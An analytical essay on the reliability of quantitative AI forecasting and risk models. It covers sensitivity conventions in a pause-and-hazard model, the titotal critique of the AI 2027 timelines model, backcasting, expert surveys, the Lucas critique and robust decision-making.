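The first two rows mostly reflect changes to the equations, although part of the first came from fixing a bug. Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. The new model gives a 9 percent chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date, compared with 50 percent in the old model. Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model the process currently matter more for takeoff speeds than evidence about parameter values.

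### What stays fixed when an input varies

Changing one input while holding the rest constant is ambiguous if the modeller has calibrated some of the other inputs to a target. In Gan's scenario, for example, the hazards are calibrated to give a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research is half as productive, the modeller can keep either the hazards or the 75 percent the same, but not both.

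Gan uses two conventions. Under *fixed hazards*, the AI systems are as dangerous as before and the full-speed probability changes. Under *normalised hazards*, Gan rescales the hazards to keep that probability at 75 percent.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. In the table, we apply Gan's equations to the 12-month pause from the scenario's calibration. For the normalised columns, we multiply every hazard by the same factor.

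| Productivity of safety research | Fixed hazards: no pause | Fixed hazards: pause | Normalised: no pause | Normalised: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fitted value | 94% | 81% | 75% | 57% |
| Fitted value | 75% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Twice the fitted value | 32% | 6% | 75% | 20% |

With normalised hazards, the pause lowers the probability by 18, 35 and 55 percentage points as safety research becomes more productive. With fixed hazards, it lowers the probability by 13, 35 and 26 points. The last reduction is smaller because, at double the fitted productivity, safety research removes much of the danger even without a pause.

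Both conventions are legitimate, but for different purposes. Fixed hazards suit a regulator who asks what would happen if safety research were less productive than expected. Normalised hazards suit someone who is fairly confident about the overall risk but unsure of the reasons for it. With normalised hazards, assuming more productive safety research means also assuming more dangerous AI, to keep the total risk the same.

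A modeller can also hold compute fixed without drawing attention to it. If safety research achieves nothing and compute doesn't grow, a pause can only add danger. But if compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start, the lab moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it resumes. In Gan's scenario, the pause adds 0.03 to cumulative hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.20 afterwards, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even without progress in safety research. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid catch-up is disproportionately dangerous, the pause could increase the probability of catastrophe instead.

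### Common errors and their direction

Drawing linked inputs independently can make the results look too certain or too uncertain, depending on the link. If the conditions that speed up growth also slow safety research, the likely cells in the nine-cell table are those on the diagonal with 29, 54 and 69 percent. The standard deviation is then 16 points, compared with 12 for independent draws. If AI speeds up both, the likely cells are 54, 54 and 51 percent, and the standard deviation is less than 2 points. Kwa draws the inputs of the simpler model independently. Because a late date requires both a high β and slow automation, late dates would be more common than in the model's results if a high β tended to occur with slow automation.

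A modeler who chooses a range for r that excludes 1 has decided before running the simulation whether acceleration will sustain itself. If the whole range is above 1, every run accelerates at first, so the model overstates how fast AI is likely to progress. It also understates the importance of r, because there are no runs with fading growth for comparison. If the whole range is below 1, the model understates both the likely speed of progress and the importance of r. Excluding either case also biases the risk estimate. Leaving out the fading case raises the average risk across the nine cells from 52 to 57 percent, and leaving out the accelerating case lowers it to 47 percent.

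Averages can also become meaningless when some runs reach infinity. Four years into the example, efficiency has risen about 16-fold if E is 0.7 and 81-fold if E is 1, but it has already reached infinity if E is 1.3, so the average is infinite. If the software caps values at a million, the average is about 333,000, and if it caps them at a billion, the average is about 333 million. The result is about a third of the cap the programmer chose. The median is 81 in every case. Average dates are usually biased low instead. Some runs never reach the milestone, and dropping them before averaging gives a date that is too early.

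Using the same functional form in every run usually makes the range of results too narrow, because the range leaves out disagreement about the equations. The central estimate could be too high or too low, and there is no way to predict which. The AI Futures Project's new equations gave dates years later than its old ones, but the next correction could move the dates earlier.

Extreme inputs can also make the software produce wrong results. Epoch AI warns that *GATE*, its model of the whole economy, becomes unreliable in some parameter ranges because the optimisation can fail. A surprising result at the edge of a range is therefore worth rerunning with smaller time steps or a different solver before anyone tries to explain it.

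## Judging whether a simulation can serve as a forecast

Sensitivity analysis shows how a model's results depend on its inputs, but not whether the model describes the world. To judge that, a reader can ask four questions:

- Does the model reproduce data that nobody used to build it?
- Does it give dated predictions that could turn out wrong?
- Does it predict better than a simple trend line?
- When new evidence arrives, do its forecasts change moderately and for stated reasons?

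The best-documented case is the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

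### The shape of the curve

The critique concentrates on the simpler of the model's two methods. This method extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. In some runs the horizon doubles at a constant pace, and in about as many others each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With the model's central value of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the accelerating runs take

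4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

for infinitely many doublings. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value and however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

The model's starting horizon was 15 minutes, and Eli Lifland, one of its developers, required a horizon of ten working years. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach that horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and excluding any speed-up from AI doing research.

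| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

An AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks couldn't do anything useful, yet in the accelerating runs it is only about eight months behind. When a reader reran the full simulation with that starting value, the median date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still in 2026. The accelerating runs depend almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10 percent. The developers gave the 10 percent no range of uncertainty, a choice Lifland describes as crude in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

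The AI Futures Project has a reasonable argument for some acceleration. An AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. But this doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland sets its strength in the newer model mostly by intuition, for example by judging how much harder it is to get from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from 100-year to 500-year tasks. When asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, he said that relying on intuition in this way was unavoidable for now.

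The developers also originally argued that growth would be faster because companies now release models sooner after training them. The shorter delay is actually a reason to expect slower growth. Suppose one company released a model seven months after training it, and another released a better one 23 months later, only one month after training. The two training runs finished 29 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

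### Checking the model against the past

A *backcast* runs a model over past dates and compares the result with what happened. It is a weaker test than prediction because modellers usually know the past data when they choose the equations, but failing it is a good reason to doubt a model. When titotal backcast the model, the results matched neither METR's earlier measurements nor plausible estimates of how much AI had already sped up research.

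The AI Futures Project blames this largely on a bug in the code. With the bug fixed, the backcast of the research speed-up and the accelerating curve both look much better, but the curve with a constant doubling time looks worse. The developers acknowledge that they were lucky with the accelerating curve, because they hadn't run a backcast before publication. They also warn against giving too much weight to one noisy trend that combines three different sets of tasks.

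*The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, lists a further problem from the critique: the curve the developers showed the public didn't match the one in their simulations. More review of the scenario might not have caught this. The developers later estimated that the model had received about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario, and early reviewers didn't raise titotal's objections.

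The model also made the conceptual error of assuming that an AI that doubles the speed of research makes software improve twice as fast from then on. But faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so progress slows again. Lifland says on AXRP that the error made the model overstate AI's effect on research before full coding automation, and is one reason the newer model gives later dates.

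Fixing the bug that titotal found delayed the median superhuman coder by about nine months. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the developers' own corrections together moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. Measured from publication, the median wait roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30, which still supports the more modest claim that 2027 was a plausible year. The AI Futures Project considers corrections of this size normal for a young field. That seems true, but it also means that the original date deserved little confidence.

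### Beating a simple trend

A model should predict better than a line drawn through past data to justify its complexity. The table compares the accelerating curve with constant doubling times of seven months (METR's average for 2019 to 2025) and 4.5 months (the model's starting pace).

| Growth in the time horizon after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 35-fold |
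| Doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 40-fold | 256-fold |
| 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10 percent shorter | 7.7-fold | 150-fold | 40,000-fold |

In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan, who then worked at METR, gave the latest horizon as 14 hours, and Lifland recalled about two hours a year earlier. These are rough figures for tasks that AI completes half the time, whereas the model uses an 80 percent success rate. But a sevenfold gain is well above the seven-month trend and fits both of the other rows. The developers were right to expect faster growth than the long-run average, but the first year doesn't show that their accelerating curve predicts better than steady exponential growth at a recent doubling time.

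The two curves should be easy to tell apart in the second year. But the best AI systems can now do most of METR's tasks, so the measurement is becoming unreliable just as the curves start to diverge.

### Grades and revisions

The AI Futures Project has also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It first estimated that events had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 it revised this to about 75 percent. An event the scenario places 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second. This conversion assumes a constant ratio, although the scenario's most important claim is that progress speeds up sharply in 2027.

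The grades test the group's judgment more than its simulation. According to Lifland, the team used the timelines and takeoff models mainly to explain its reasoning. The takeoff model influenced the spacing of some milestones, but the team didn't derive the whole scenario from the models, partly because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

The forecasts have since moved in both directions. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and around 2030 by early 2026. The new December 2025 model also gave later dates for coding automation, mostly because its equations were different, but the April 2026 update moved them earlier. Lifland had already told AXRP that a new Anthropic model and the company's revenue growth might move his forecast earlier.

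Revising a forecast is better than refusing to revise it. A revision shows that the earlier forecast was poor, given what people knew at the time, only if it was caused by mistakes rather than events. The December 2025 revision was largely caused by mistakes.

Wide distributions also make a forecast hard to refute. In the interview, Lifland gave about a 20 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, with a 75th percentile in the late 2030s or around 2040. A sceptic might give 2 percent by the same date. If the Automated Coder arrives by then, the odds between the two forecasters shift tenfold in Lifland's favour, but if it doesn't, they shift only 1.2-fold (0.98/0.80) towards the sceptic, which shouldn't change anybody's mind much. The group's November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is easier to check, but it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

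### Detailed models with rough inputs

The dispute over Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, is about its presentation as well as its accuracy. One reader objected that 40 pages, growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation make the paper look much better supported than its inputs are. The reader's main example was the estimate of how far AI could improve beyond human learning. Forethought guessed, for instance, that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and the reader saw no reason why the figure couldn't be 3,000 or 3 million.

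Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper estimates the inputs from several angles. In his view, precise equations make the reasoning transparent, let other people try their own numbers and show more accurately what the assumptions imply. He accepted that the uncertainty about the limits of software is far greater than the simulation's range. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of the explosion's size and added more warnings.

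We can check how much this input matters by setting the limit absurdly far away. Training the first AI able to do all AI research might take 10^28 calculations. If a single calculation were somehow enough, the limit would be 28 orders of magnitude away, compared with 16 at the top of Forethought's range. Using 28 in the simulation, with the other inputs at their medians, raises progress in the first year from 4.4 years' worth to about 6.5.

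So the conclusion that progress could easily be three times as fast as now doesn't depend on knowing the limit. The objection is much stronger for the total size of the explosion, because a run that keeps accelerating stops only near the limit. A reader can trust one output of a model more than another, even when both use the same weak input.

### No catastrophes to learn from

All the tests so far are about capability. The probability of catastrophe is harder to check, because no AI catastrophe has happened and a run of safe years is only weak evidence about the risk. Five safe years would have a 95 percent probability if today's hazard were 1 percent a year, and a 99.5 percent probability if it were 0.1 percent. They therefore favour the lower hazard by a factor of only 1.05, and they are even weaker evidence about the hazard of AI systems that don't exist yet.

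Economists have had a similar argument about climate models. In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck criticised the models governments use to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. He argued that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, that nobody knows how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and that the equations linking temperature to economic damage have little basis in theory or data. The models are weakest for extreme warming, which matters most for policy. Pindyck thought they gave an illusion of knowledge, and preferred a simpler analysis of plausible catastrophic outcomes and their rough probabilities.

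The hazard function in an AI-risk model, like the damage function in a climate model, has little data to support it. Gan's hazards, for example, rest on judgments and assumptions. AI modellers may be in a worse position than climate scientists, who at least have physical laws and temperature records. Pindyck's alternative avoids false precision, but it doesn't provide the missing data and also relies on judgment about the size and probability of a catastrophe.

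Modellers apply both the Jones equation and the AI Futures Model's measure of research taste far outside the range of existing data. A model can fit all of that data and still forecast badly once AI moves beyond that range.

### When behaviour changes with policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people base their behaviour partly on the policies they expect. A relationship that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one. For example, a central bank might observe that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If it then raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms will come to expect higher inflation, and the relationship may disappear.

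Suppose a government announces that AI labs must pause capability research for 12 months, starting a year from now. A modeller who assumes that the labs carry on as usual until then will predict a delay of 12 months. But a lab that normally uses half its compute for capability research could raise the share to 95 percent before the pause. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the lab would move about 1.4 times as fast and make 16.5 months of progress in 12. The pause would then cost it only 7.5 months. (This ignores feedback from better AI, which would reduce the delay further.)

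Lucas's critique is a reason to model what labs want rather than just what they have done. Race models do this by having labs respond to the rules. But modellers then have to assume payoffs, such as the value of winning, that nobody has measured.

Forecasts can also change behaviour without any new policy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of early AGI might similarly attract investment that helps bring AGI about sooner, or it might frighten governments into slowing development, which would make the forecast look wrong. A forecast's accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how good the reasoning behind it was.

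### Models compared with panels and trends

The best argument for explicit models is that people can find their mistakes. If the AI Futures Project had only written that a superhuman coder seemed plausible in 2027, titotal couldn't have found a coding error or shown that the starting horizon hardly mattered. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their corrections. Kokotajlo gives another example in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. He disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and found that it assumed a running cost for transformative AI 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, a difference the two might never have discovered by comparing general impressions.

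In its response, the group also argues that people can't avoid forecasting. Somebody who starts law school without thinking about AGI is implicitly assuming that it is far enough away for the degree to be worth getting. The group thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is right if readers treat the model as one piece of evidence, but titotal worried that people were basing life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. Readers can mistake a guess for a measurement when it is published as a probability, particularly if they never see the code.

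Expert panels can consider things that a model leaves out, but their answers vary with how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap could reflect slow adoption, but changes in wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. Participants don't have to show how they reached their answers, so it is hard to tell which new evidence, if any, justified the change.

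Experts have a mixed record even on questions with known answers. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their text and had people check it, describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress. The AI researchers did better in the second year, but the general forecasters were still too low. Forecasters who can predict next year's test scores may still not be able to predict AGI.

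Trend extrapolation is easier to check than a simulation and uses few assumptions, so it is a good choice for forecasting the next year or two. It can't predict a break in the trend, and companies may train AI to do well on the tests used to measure the trend. It also can't be used to answer policy questions, such as what would happen if compute stopped growing. A simulation can, but its answers are only as good as its equations. For a forecast one year ahead, a reader should probably start from the trend and ask the modeller to justify any departure from it.

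### Policies that do tolerably across models

Robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, doesn't require a trusted forecast. Analysts run a proposed policy through many plausible models, look for the conditions under which it fails, and change it to reduce the failures. They aim for a policy that does tolerably under all the models, even if it isn't the best under any.

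The table illustrates this with results from Gan's equations, giving the probability of catastrophe for three policies under two assumptions about safety research. A policy's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best of the three under the same assumption. In the second column, compute doesn't grow during the pause.

| | Safety research works as Gan assumes | Safety research achieves nothing | Largest regret |
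|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 75% | 75% | 40 points |
| Slower takeoff, 36 months | 35% | 82% | 7 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | 40% | 76% | 5 points |

The pause isn't the best choice in either column, but its largest regret is smaller than any other option's. A planner who is more than 55 percent sure that safety research works gets a lower expected risk from the slower takeoff. A planner who doesn't trust any such probability has a good reason to prefer the pause.

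This result depends on which models are in the table, and both columns describe a lab without rivals. With rivals, a one-sided pause could backfire, as the risk ceiling on the leader did in Gan's model of two countries, so an analyst should add that case before recommending a pause. Even with this method, an analyst must still judge what is plausible. Lifland makes a related point about advice to act robustly under extreme uncertainty, arguing that giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years would lead to very different plans from taking AI companies' short forecasts seriously.

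Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI systems. They separate these from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as very strict near-term safety requirements. Those policies need regular review. One reason to reconsider them would be evidence that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or has automated more than half of AI research.

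Even the robust investments have limits. Spending on preparation takes money from other uses, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones. New institutions take years to build, so on the shortest timelines they would arrive too late. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses to particular milestones, because officials can't specify in advance what each one will mean. AI has passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without much change in policy.
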